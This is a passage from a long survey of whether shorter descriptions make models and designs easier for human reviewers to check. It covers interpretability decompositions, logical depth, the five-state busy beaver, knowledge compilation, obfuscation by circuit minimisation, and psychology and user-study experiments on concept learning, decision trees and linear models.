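The paper gives 13,993 for the last row, apparently because it multiplies by 7 where the formula adds 7. The published autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure. The sparsest description has only one active item but isn't the shortest, because that item's address is so long. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, which captures only 93% of the variation in the numbers, while the other two are exact.

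Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest autoencoder's features looked like whole digits, close to copies of the training images, while the densest one's looked like small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. Strokes probably seem the most sensible parts to most people, but that is an impression from looking at the pictures, and the experiment did not test it on people.

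They think an explanation needs independent additivity as well as a short description. This means that a person must be able to understand each feature separately and explain the whole by adding up the explanations of the parts. The requirement is close to Lipton's decomposability. Without it, a reader would have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs.

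The bit counts also leave out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that its description length is fixed and becomes negligible as the data grow, like the length of the interpreter in the invariance theorem. But someone who wants to check only a handful of outputs may spend most of their effort learning what the features mean.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the 67 million parameters of a small language model into simple components and look for the fewest components that can account for the output on each input. Their ultimate aim is a short description of the computation the network performs. They call the length of the parameters involved "merely a proxy measure" and say that the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a component is.

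Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of how the proxy can fail, a decomposition with one custom-made component for each input in the training data. Each output then needs only one component, and it is hard to use fewer. But the collection is a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. To rule it out, the researchers require that the components an input does not need can be removed in any combination, in whole or in part, without changing the output. They had to add this condition, which like independent additivity concerns how the parts fit together, because a short description does not guarantee it.

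There is also a theoretical case for compression. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the recipient's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. They give an upper limit on this complexity that can be calculated from the model's structure, and derive a condition under which compressing the structure guarantees more concise explanations. It would take an experiment to find out whether a particular reader and model satisfy that condition.

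### Short descriptions that take a long time to work out

Even when everyone agrees on the language, a reader may not learn much from a short description until someone has run it. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called logical depth. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The allowance of s bits keeps a slow program from setting the depth when a slightly longer one is much faster.

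A record of coin tosses needs a long description but is shallow, because its shortest program just contains the tosses and prints them. A deep object has a short description, but there is no quick way to produce the object from it. Under Bennett's slow growth law, as stated in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process is unlikely to.

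Turing machines show how large the gap between length and running time can be. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. At each step it looks up its current state and the symbol in front of it in a table, which tells it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. This is a complete machine with five states:

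| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, B | write 1, go left, C |
| B | write 1, go right, C | write 1, go right, B |
| C | write 1, go right, D | write 0, go left, E |
| D | write 1, go left, A | write 1, go left, D |
| E | write 1, go right, stop | write 0, go left, A |

There are about 16.7 trillion such tables, so picking one out takes 44 bits. When started in state A on a tape of zeros, this one runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it holds the record, meaning that no five-state machine that eventually stops runs for longer. The name "busy beaver" refers to the search for such record-holders. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which determines whether each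 of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. The proof-checking program Coq has verified it.

Each of the ten instructions is trivial to follow, but a person who carried out one per second, day and night, would need about a year and a half to finish. The machine therefore badly fails Lipton's test of simulatability, even though its description is only 44 bits long.

People do understand this machine, because the mathematician Pascal Michel found a better description of it in 1993. The machine in effect repeatedly transforms a number x, which starts at 0. If x = 3k, the next number is 5k + 6. If x = 3k + 1, the next number is 5k + 9. If x = 3k + 2, the machine stops. The numbers are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the machine stops there. A reader can check all fifteen in a few minutes. Michel's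 rule can be worked out from the machine's table alone, but nothing in the table suggests that such a rule exists.

A long running time does not by itself make the result deep. This machine's final tape is almost entirely the pattern 001, repeated 4,095 times, and a somewhat longer program could print it directly in far fewer steps. The tape is therefore fairly shallow if the allowance s is large enough to include that longer program.

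How far these results apply to a reviewer depends on the kind of design. An ordinary formula has no loops, so a computer evaluates each node once, and a six-node formula cannot take millions of steps. A short program can take that many, as can a small circuit with feedback or memory. Logical depth measures computing time, but a person may reach the answer through a proof or a shortcut like Michel's. No theorem shows how often such shortcuts exist in the designs that engineers care about.

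### Compact encodings that make questions harder to answer

Designs without loops can be hard to understand for a different reason. A reviewer usually wants to know more than the output for one input, such as whether the alarm can ever go off while the safety switch is on, or whether the new circuit always agrees with the old one. How hard these questions are to answer depends heavily on how the design is written.

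In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis compared more than a dozen formats for functions with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They examined how compactly each format can express the same functions and which questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the design's size. In general, a computer can answer fewer questions in polynomial time when the format is more compact.

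One of the least compact but most convenient formats is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a flow chart of questions about the inputs, in the same order along every path. Once that order is fixed, each function has exactly one smallest diagram, and a computer can find it efficiently from any other OBDD for the function. It can then check whether two designs always agree by reducing both diagrams and comparing them. In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) contrast this with formulas in 3-CNF, a format that lists conditions on up to three inputs at a time. Checking whether two such formulas always agree is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially growing time in the worst case.

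Darwiche and Marquis also analysed a format called DNNF, which combines inputs using "and" and "or" but doesn't let the parts joined by an "and" share inputs. DNNF can be much more compact than OBDDs, and a computer can still check quickly whether any input produces a yes. But no polynomial-time method can count those inputs, or check whether two designs agree, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

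An OBDD can be far larger than a circuit that computes the same function. A circuit can compute the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers with roughly n² gates, but Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the size of every OBDD for this digit grows exponentially with n. Answering a question in time proportional to the size of the diagram can still be slow if the diagram has billions of nodes. The results therefore do not show that a reviewer should always prefer the longer format. They also compare different formats. Within one format, a computer can normally answer questions about a smaller design faster, which is an argument for complexity penalties.

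Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of analysis to explanations, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Suppose a model has refused someone a loan on the basis of yes-or-no facts. The applicant might ask how few facts would have to change to reverse the decision, whether certain facts were enough to settle it regardless of the rest, or what the smallest such set of facts is. Barceló and colleagues worked out the worst-case difficulty of each question:

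| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Whether given facts settle the decision | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The NP-complete and coNP-complete entries have no known polynomial-time method, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. These results broadly support the common view that neural networks are less interpretable than trees and linear models. One question is also hard for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to explain.

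A neural network can be far more compact than a decision tree. For a rule that outputs yes when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on, a tree needs 1,048,576 endpoints, while a network needs only about 20 hidden units. The rule takes one short sentence in English, and anyone who can count can understand it. The worst-case results don't rule out easy cases like this, and they don't describe how a person would work out the answer. With ten inputs, the difficulty disappears because a computer can immediately try all 1,024 combinations.

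### Minimal circuits as a form of obfuscation

Cryptographers have studied obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it computes the same function but is, in some precise sense, unintelligible. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved that the strongest natural version of obfuscation is impossible in general, and suggested a weaker one called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient program can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

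They then gave a simple construction with a one-line proof. It arranges all possible circuits in a fixed order. Given a circuit C, it searches the circuits no larger than C and outputs the first one that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and function, the search goes through the same candidates and gives the same output, so nobody can tell which circuit was the original. If the order puts smaller circuits first, the output is a smallest possible circuit for the function, so minimising a circuit in this way counts as obfuscating it. The number of candidates grows exponentially with circuit size, which makes the method impractically slow for large circuits, so cryptographers call it an inefficient obfuscator.

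It erases every choice the designer made beyond the function itself. One engineer may have built the circuit from an adder and a comparator, and another from a large table of cases. The output would be the same for both, so it cannot show which design was used. Barak and colleagues use similar reasoning about watermarks, hidden marks that identify the owner of a program. An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would remove watermarks, since its output could not reveal whether the input had carried one.

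Some of those lost choices matter to a reviewer. For example, in a circuit that outputs (A and B) or (not A and C) or (B and C), the last term is logically redundant, because whenever B and C are both on, one of the first two terms is too. Engineers include such terms deliberately. If B and C are on and A switches off, the "not A" signal arrives slightly late, and without the third term the output can briefly drop. A search for a smaller equivalent circuit may return the version with four gates instead of six, which has the same truth table but no protection against this glitch. A reviewer couldn't tell from the shorter circuit that anyone had thought about timing. Searches that evolve circuits from random starting points have no designer's structure to lose, but they also score circuits by what they do.

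The proof works for any fixed order of circuits, including one that runs from the clearest to the most confusing. With that order, the method would output the clearest equivalent circuit of at most the original size, and it would still satisfy the definition of an indistinguishability obfuscator. The definition only guarantees that the output does not depend on which equivalent circuit went in. The proof therefore does not show that every minimal design is unreadable.

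Minimising can also make a design clearer. "The alarm sounds if the system is armed and the door is open, or if the system is armed and the window is open" takes three gates. "The alarm sounds if the system is armed and the door or window is open" takes two and is easier to read.

Under Goldwasser and Rothblum's definition, obfuscation is best-possible if anything an efficient program can extract from the obfuscated circuit can also be extracted from every other circuit of the same size and function. Reducing an OBDD to its unique smallest form meets this standard perfectly, as long as the output must be an OBDD. Their example is a password check that accepts a single string of bits. Its smallest OBDD tests the bits one at a time and rejects at the first wrong one, so anyone can read the password off the only path that leads to acceptance. The obfuscation hides nothing, but it is still the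 best possible because every OBDD for that function reveals the password.

For general circuits, a reader may even learn more from the smallest version than from the original. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that indistinguishability obfuscation and best-possible obfuscation are equivalent when the obfuscator is efficient, but their proof does not cover the slow search through all circuits. That search may find a small circuit that no efficient method could find from the original, and they remark that for some functions this reveals a great deal of information.

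## Psychology experiments on description length and learning

The strongest evidence that short designs help readers comes from psychology. In several kinds of experiment, people learned and remembered patterns with short descriptions more easily. Engineers sometimes rely on this work. Abudy and colleagues, for example, call MDL "cognitively motivated" because human learning behaviour agrees with it. But the psychologists also had to choose a language before measuring length, and their results depend on that choice.

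### Rules for sorting amoebas

A Boolean concept is a category defined by yes-or-no features joined with "and", "or" and "not", such as "large and not striped". The best-known study of how hard these concepts are to learn, Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), tested 41 kinds of concept on 215 people. Participants saw pictures of imaginary amoebas whose nuclei differed in features such as size, shape and shading. Members of a made-up species filled the upper half of the screen, and all the other amoebas the lower half. The pictures disappeared after 10 to 20 seconds, and participants then had to judge, one amoeba at a time, whether each belonged to the species.

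Feldman measured a concept's complexity by the number of literals, or mentions of a feature, in the shortest equivalent formula. Suppose the nuclei of a species come in four varieties:

- large, dark and round
- large, dark and oval
- small, light and round
- small, light and oval

This list has 12 literals. Shape makes no difference, because both shapes appear with each permitted combination of size and shade. Removing shape shortens the list to "large and dark, or small and light", which has four literals ("small" counts as "not large"). No formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not" is shorter.

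Accuracy fell as the number of literals rose. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas, rather than the larger, was labeled as the species. Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy, so length alone explained less than half. Chater (2000) called the result important in *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published with the study, but noted that Boolean concepts are a restricted domain. Fass and Feldman (2002) later found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that description length also accounted well for how people learn categories defined by two dimensions.

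Six of the 41 concepts have three features and four members. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins introduced them in 1961, and psychologists have used them as a standard test since. The species above is one of the six, called type II. Feldman used approximate methods to find the lengths, because finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, and the results matched the order of difficulty exactly. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) found shorter formulas for some of the concepts, and the corrected lengths no longer matched that order.

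Type III shows what went wrong. Feldman's formula for it has six literals: "not a, and not both b and c; or a and c without b". The formula "neither a nor c; or c without b" picks out the same four objects with four literals. The table gives the lengths for all six types, along with the lengths in a language that also has an operation for "same as":

| Type | Difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Shortest with "and", "or" and "not" | Shortest with "same as" added |
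|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | second easiest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | about equal to IV and V | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | about equal to III and V | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | about equal to III and IV | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | hardest | 10 | 10 | 3 |

After the correction, types II and III have the same length, although people find type II easier. Allowing descriptions to use "same as" makes the predictions much worse. Type VI, the hardest for people, then needs fewer literals than type III.

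One response, in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009), was to measure how many members of a category remain members when one of their features is reversed, instead of measuring formulas. This measure puts the six types in the right order of difficulty without any adjustable parameters.

Another response was to infer the language from people's behaviour. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman ran large concept-learning experiments and compared many candidate sets of logical operations by how well each predicted people's learning curves. The set that fitted best had more operations than logic requires. Languages built on a single operation such as "not both", which can express every Boolean concept much as eml can express every elementary function, fitted poorly. There is some reason to think that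 length in a language chosen this way tracks human difficulty, but no such evidence supports a node count based on whatever operations a programmer happened to supply.

### Sequences and shapes as small programs

Stanislas Dehaene's research group in France has applied the same idea to sequences and drawings. The group hypothesizes that people store a regular pattern as a short program in a "language of thought", and that the length of the shortest program determines how hard the pattern is to remember.

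Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The language of geometry*, asked 23 French adults to predict where a dot would appear next among the eight corners of an octagon. Going steadily round the octagon has a complexity of 5 in their language, and people guessed wrong only 2.5% of the time. For a sequence that traced two squares, with a complexity of 8, the error rate was 23.5%. Irregular sequences, with a complexity of 16, were harder than any regular one. Errors didn't always rise with complexity, since people made more of them on a sequence of complexity 7 than on one of complexity 8 that traced two arcs.

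*A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) reduces this language to two sounds, A and B. A program can keep the same sound, switch to the other one, and repeat any group of instructions, including groups that already contain repeats. The sequence AABBAABBAABBAABB becomes "eight times: play the sound twice, then switch". Participants heard a sequence at least eight times and then pressed a key whenever a sound was wrong.

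In an experiment with 28 participants and 16-tone sequences, program length correlated at 0.94 with people's complexity ratings and at 0.98 with a combined score for slowness and errors. Four of the sequences alternated tones in runs of a single length, which was 1, 2, 4 or 8. Their programs are equally long, and people did about equally well on all four. On the hardest sequence, people caught only 41% of the wrong tones.

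The effect shrank as the sequences got shorter:

| Tones in the sequence | Participants | Added delay per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 | 52 milliseconds |
| 12 | 20 | 24 milliseconds |
| 8 | 32 | 11 milliseconds |
| 6 | 23 | 1 millisecond (not statistically significant) |

The delays are adjusted for errors and for how unusual each wrong tone was. Planton and colleagues think people can hold six tones in memory without compressing them.

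The correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 are also less impressive than they look, because they come from averages over all the participants for just ten sequences. When Planton and colleagues pooled the experiments with tones and calculated the correlation for each participant separately, it averaged 0.31.

They also changed the language after seeing the results. The shortest program for ABBAAB divides it into AB, BA and AB, splitting the pairs BB and AA. People did worse on patterns like this than the program length predicted, apparently because they hear a run of identical tones as a unit. A new rule against splitting runs raised the complexity of ABBAAB from 5 to 9 and improved the overall fit. The change is reasonable, but it means that the best-fitting measure was partly fitted to the data it explains. However, the original language came from the octagon experiments, and even before the change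 it predicted performance better than six rival measures.

In *A language of thought for the mental representation of geometric shapes*, Sablé-Meyer, Ellis and colleagues measured the complexity of a shape by the length of a program for drawing it with a pen. The program for a square is "repeat twice: repeat twice: trace a line, then turn by one right angle". Its length is 5, counting the two repeats, the line, the turn and the number one. The experiment used 68 shapes and 125 adults recruited online, who looked at a shape for as long as they wanted and then picked it out from six similar ones. When times were averaged over shapes with equally long programs, program length explained 68% of the variation in viewing time and 73% in choice time. But across individual shapes, the overall darkness of the picture had a larger effect on both times than program length did.

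A second experiment, with 170 adults, tested a prediction that would hold for almost any language with repeats and subprograms. A large square whose outline is made of small circles should be about as hard as a square plus a circle, however many circles there are. Adding the difficulty of the two shapes in this way explained 64% of the variation in viewing time and 86% in choice time for such nested figures. This is good evidence that people reuse a part they have already understood, which a count of every line on the page would not capture.

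Program length is no longer the best single predictor of human choice times for these shapes. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested modern image-recognition networks on the same 68 shapes in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*. A better predictor was the best network's measure of how confusable the six choices were, which had a correlation of 0.54 with choice times after allowing for darkness. Adding program length to this measure raised the correlation to 0.71, so length still provides information that the measure lacks.

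People do not always use the shortest program. In *Constituency tests in human adults' language of thought for geometry*, Revencu and Dehaene showed 50 adults animations of a pen drawing shapes that could be built from either two identical parts or two different ones. Participants then had to recognise the finished shape in two colours. Their error rate was about 4 percentage points higher when the colours divided the shape differently from the animation. The finished shape was the same in both cases, so the way someone first sees a design put together can affect how they represent it.

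### Preferring one cause to two

People also judge explanations partly by their simplicity. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told participants about an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease caused both symptoms, or two diseases each caused one. When the explanations differed only in simplicity, people preferred the single disease. When Lombrozo gave figures showing that the pair of diseases was more likely, many people still chose the single disease, and it took disproportionately strong evidence for them to choose the pair. Participants who chose the single disease when it was the less likely explanation later overestimated how common it was.

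This last result should worry anyone who relies on short designs to make review easier. A reviewer who finds a formula satisfying because it is simple may be less inclined to doubt it, even if it is wrong.

People's judgments of simplicity also differ from a count of parts. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people judge an explanation's simplicity mainly by its number of unexplained causes. An explanation in which one root cause produces two other causes can therefore seem simpler than one with two independent causes, even though it has more parts.

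People's preference for simple explanations can reverse outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate explanations from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and other websites. Simplicity did not predict the ratings, and people preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In *Explanatory Preferences for Complexity Matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) found that people expect a complex event to have a complex explanation. An engineer might distrust a three-part explanation of a power-station failure as too simple, although none of these experiments tested engineers.

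### Learning a pattern and checking a design

Feldman's participants had to discover a rule from examples, whereas a reviewer usually has the rule already. Type VI is the hardest of the six classic concepts to learn from examples, but it can be stated as "an even number of the three features are present", which a reader can apply immediately. How hard a pattern is to learn from examples therefore does not reliably predict how hard its description is to read.

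The patterns were also tiny, with at most four features in Feldman's concepts and 16 tones in the longest sequences. Nobody knows whether the same relationship holds for a circuit with thousands of parts, where a reader can't hold the shortest description in mind and has to work through it on paper.

The experiments with wrong tones are the most like fault-finding, and they suggest that people notice a departure from a pattern more readily when the pattern is compressible. But the participants already knew the correct sequence. A reviewer of a machine-made design often has no correct version to compare it with, and so can miss an omission like the missing gravity in the short pendulum formula. The effect of complexity also depends on the kind of fault. When Planton and colleagues replaced a tone with a third sound that never belonged in the sequence, people caught it 96% of the time in the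 16-tone experiment, and complexity made little difference.

### Familiar groupings in chess

Most of these experiments used simple or invented material to minimize the effect of prior knowledge. Expert reviewers have a lot of prior knowledge, and research on chess shows how much it can change what counts as short. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. On their first attempt to rebuild a middle-game position, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner.

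Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups, which they called chunks. A castled king with its rook and pawns is one item to a master and five or six to a beginner. A real position and a random one can contain the same pieces, so a count of parts gives them the same score, but only the real one has a short description in the master's vocabulary. The study had only three players. Gobet and Simon later combined results from many studies and found that masters do have a small advantage on random boards (*Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill*, 1996).

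If expertise in engineering or physics works similarly, a compact design made of unfamiliar combinations could be more like the random board. An expert might understand a larger circuit with a familiar adder and comparator more quickly than a smaller one with no recognisable parts, because their training might help little with the smaller circuit.

Familiar patterns can also keep people from noticing better solutions. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players positions with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the well-known sequence and missed the shorter one. They reported that they were still looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first solution.

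## Experiments with readers of decision trees, rules and linear models

In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand, or that only size matters. Several research groups have since given people a finished model and tested what they could do with it. These experiments are closer to a reviewer's work than the experiments on learning are.

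### Counting the steps a reader carries out

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to run models by hand. Each person worked with a logistic regression, a small neural network and a decision tree drawn as a flow chart. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The network required several pages of similar arithmetic. People first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one set of inputs, then said what the answer would be after a small change to one input. The data were invented, so people couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

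| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The percentages cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Guessing would give about 50% on each question and 25% on both. The 54% for the network is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, even though people could still see the calculations they had just made.

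Slack and colleagues wanted one number that would predict these results for any kind of model. They chose the operation count, the number of basic steps a computer executes to get from an input to the answer. In a decision tree, the program takes three steps at each fork (looking up an input value, checking whether it has reached an endpoint and making a comparison) and two more at the endpoint. In one of their trees, an input that passes five forks takes 17 operations, and an input that passes ten takes 32. The tree's node count is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the easy question from the hard one.

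People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for decision trees but showed no clear trend for regressions or networks, although Slack and colleagues summarise the result as a general fall. The effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of format when comparing the three kinds of model, because the trees were pictures, the others were arithmetic exercises, and every network took more operations than every regression.

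### Extra lines and extra ideas

A decision set is a collection of separate if-then rules, and it can grow in several ways. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used rules about imaginary aliens to test which kind of growth slows readers most. They recruited 900 people and kept 367 after removing those who failed the practice questions or stalled for more than five minutes.

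Some of the rule sets had more lines, some had more terms in each recommendation, and some mentioned the relevant inputs more often. Others introduced new concepts, which Lage and colleagues call cognitive chunks. For example, a rule set might define "unwell" as "coughing or hoarse" and then use the new word in later rules. The table gives the average time that each addition cost people who answered correctly:

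| Addition | Extra seconds, medicine rules | Extra seconds, food rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more mention of the relevant inputs | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicine, but the effect of repeated mentions was not significant for either. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of lines and terms were significant only for food, but their p-values indicate that these effects were significant only for medicine.

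The pattern was similar whether people predicted a recommendation, checked one or answered a "what if" question. "What if" questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions and led to more mistakes. No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, and Lage and colleagues think people coped with harder rules by taking longer, which a reviewer with a fixed number of hours cannot always do.

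When a rule set defined a concept once and then referred to it by name, people took about 13 seconds longer on medicine questions and 8 seconds longer on food questions than when the full phrase appeared each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help. The experiment's design may explain part of this result. As they describe in their longer report, people needed every concept to answer correctly, so each one added a compulsory step, whereas readers could skim past an irrelevant line. The names were also new, and each appeared only twice after its definition, so people had little chance to benefit from learning them.

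### Invented concepts in logic programs

New concepts can save much more reading than they did in the alien rules. A logic program is a set of rules from which a computer can derive facts, and some learning programs invent concepts to make the rules shorter. For example, defining "great-grandparent" using only "father" and "mother" takes eight rules with three conditions each, or 24 conditions in total, because each of the three links in the chain may be a father or a mother. If the program first invents a concept that covers both fathers and mothers, it needs only five conditions, two to define the concept and three to define "great-grandparent" with it.

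Ute Schmid, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested readers on family relationships, including grandfather, great-grandfather and ancestor, and measured how quickly they answered questions about a family tree. The results partly supported their hypothesis that programs are easier to understand when invented concepts make them shorter. People who saw meaningful names were not consistently faster than people who saw meaningless ones, although the researchers had expected recognisable names to help. Encouraging people to think up a good name for a concept made no clear difference either. Summarising this work, Lage and colleagues say only that recognisable intermediate concepts can sometimes shorten the time readers need.

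In later work (2018), Muggleton and colleagues measured comprehensibility by whether people could apply a learned program correctly to new cases. They also recorded how long people inspected the program and whether they could work out what its concepts meant.

An invented concept may be worth introducing only when it replaces a lot of text. In the family example it replaces eight near-identical rules, while in the alien rules it replaced a phrase that occurred twice. This would explain why the two sets of results differ, but it is a guess. A description-length score already accounts for the text saved, since it counts the definition once and then each use, but it leaves out the reader's effort in going back to look up the definition.

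### How far down the tree the answer lies

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues varied tree size and question difficulty separately. Their readers were 69 researchers, university staff and students, 52 of whom completed every part. The trees had 3 to 11 endpoints and sorted animals into groups such as mammals and birds.

| Task | Correct answers |
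|---|---|
| Classify an animal by following the tree | 98% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96% |
| Say which features would have to change to put an animal in another group | 88% |
| Find an unusual property within a group, such as flightlessness in birds | 73% |

The strongest influence on speed was question depth, which is the number of forks between the top of the tree and the deepest endpoint the reader needs. On the classification task, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra endpoints elsewhere in the tree also slowed readers down, but less consistently, and not on easy questions.

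Two trees of the same size can therefore require very different amounts of work. In a balanced tree with eight endpoints, every case passes three forks. A lopsided tree that splits off one endpoint at a time has the same number of nodes, but a case may pass between one and seven forks. If nine cases in ten leave at the first fork, the average is at most 1.6 forks. For this reason, Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top, which a penalty on node count does not encourage.

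Depth is a less useful guide when people look for an unusual property, because they have to scan most of the tree. Piltaver and colleagues think the tree's total size mattered more in this task than in the other three. Of the four tasks, this one is the closest to fault-finding. Data mining experts got 89% of the questions right and students 64%, the largest gap between the two groups on any task. But there were only eight questions, and the differences in time between larger and smaller trees were not statistically significant. Size had little measurable effect on accuracy in any task.

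People also rated how hard 11 of the trees were to comprehend, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of endpoints, so endpoint count predicts very well how hard a small tree looks. In side-by-side comparisons scored from −3 to 3, people favoured a tree with 4 endpoints over one with 10 by an average of 1.9. They also favoured meaningful labels over meaningless ones by 1.5 and a diagram over plain text by 2.3, although neither labels nor layout changes the node count. When people checked a statement against a tree, a negation in the statement had a larger effect than extra depth, endpoints or branches.

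The format of a model can also change how well people use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested business students on models for credit decisions. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case, and they preferred this format. With larger models, they answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently, although this pattern was weaker in parts of the experiment. None had used any of the formats before.

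Other studies have found advantages for other formats. According to Lage and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred trees to tables for games. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared decision sets with rule lists, in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. People described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set, presumably because they could read each rule on its own.

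### Predicting a model, following it and correcting it

In most of these tasks, people try to reproduce what a model does. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) also tested whether people take a model's good advice and reject its bad advice. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

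One version of the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight features. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, but everyone could see all eight features of every apartment. The two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the model looked, not from the quality of its predictions.

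In the two experiments that tested how well people could predict the model's output, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed most accurately, and those who saw all eight weights guessed least accurately.

People who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, users would have made more accurate estimates on average by copying the model's prices. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights followed the model less, and made worse estimates, than people who saw the short formula or no formula.

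Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The number of features had no strong effect on these corrections. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

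Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, in which people again saw the model first. But when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, those who saw the weights did about as well as those who did not.

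Correcting mistakes is the outcome that matters most to a reviewer. Someone who can predict a model's output will reproduce its faults too, adding $350,000 for the third bathroom just as the model does. Following good advice matters to someone using a sound model, but a reviewer has to find out whether the model is sound. The two-feature model leaves out bedrooms, as the short pendulum formula leaves out gravity, but still gives reasonable prices for ordinary apartments.

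The experiments do contain one good argument for a readable formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading the weights, noticing the large one on bathrooms and working out where it would lead to absurd prices. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. A reviewer's job is more like their search for weak points than the participants' task of pricing one apartment after another. A short list of weights is presumably quicker to search than a long one, but the experiments did not measure how well people search for faults this way.

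### When people prefer the longer model

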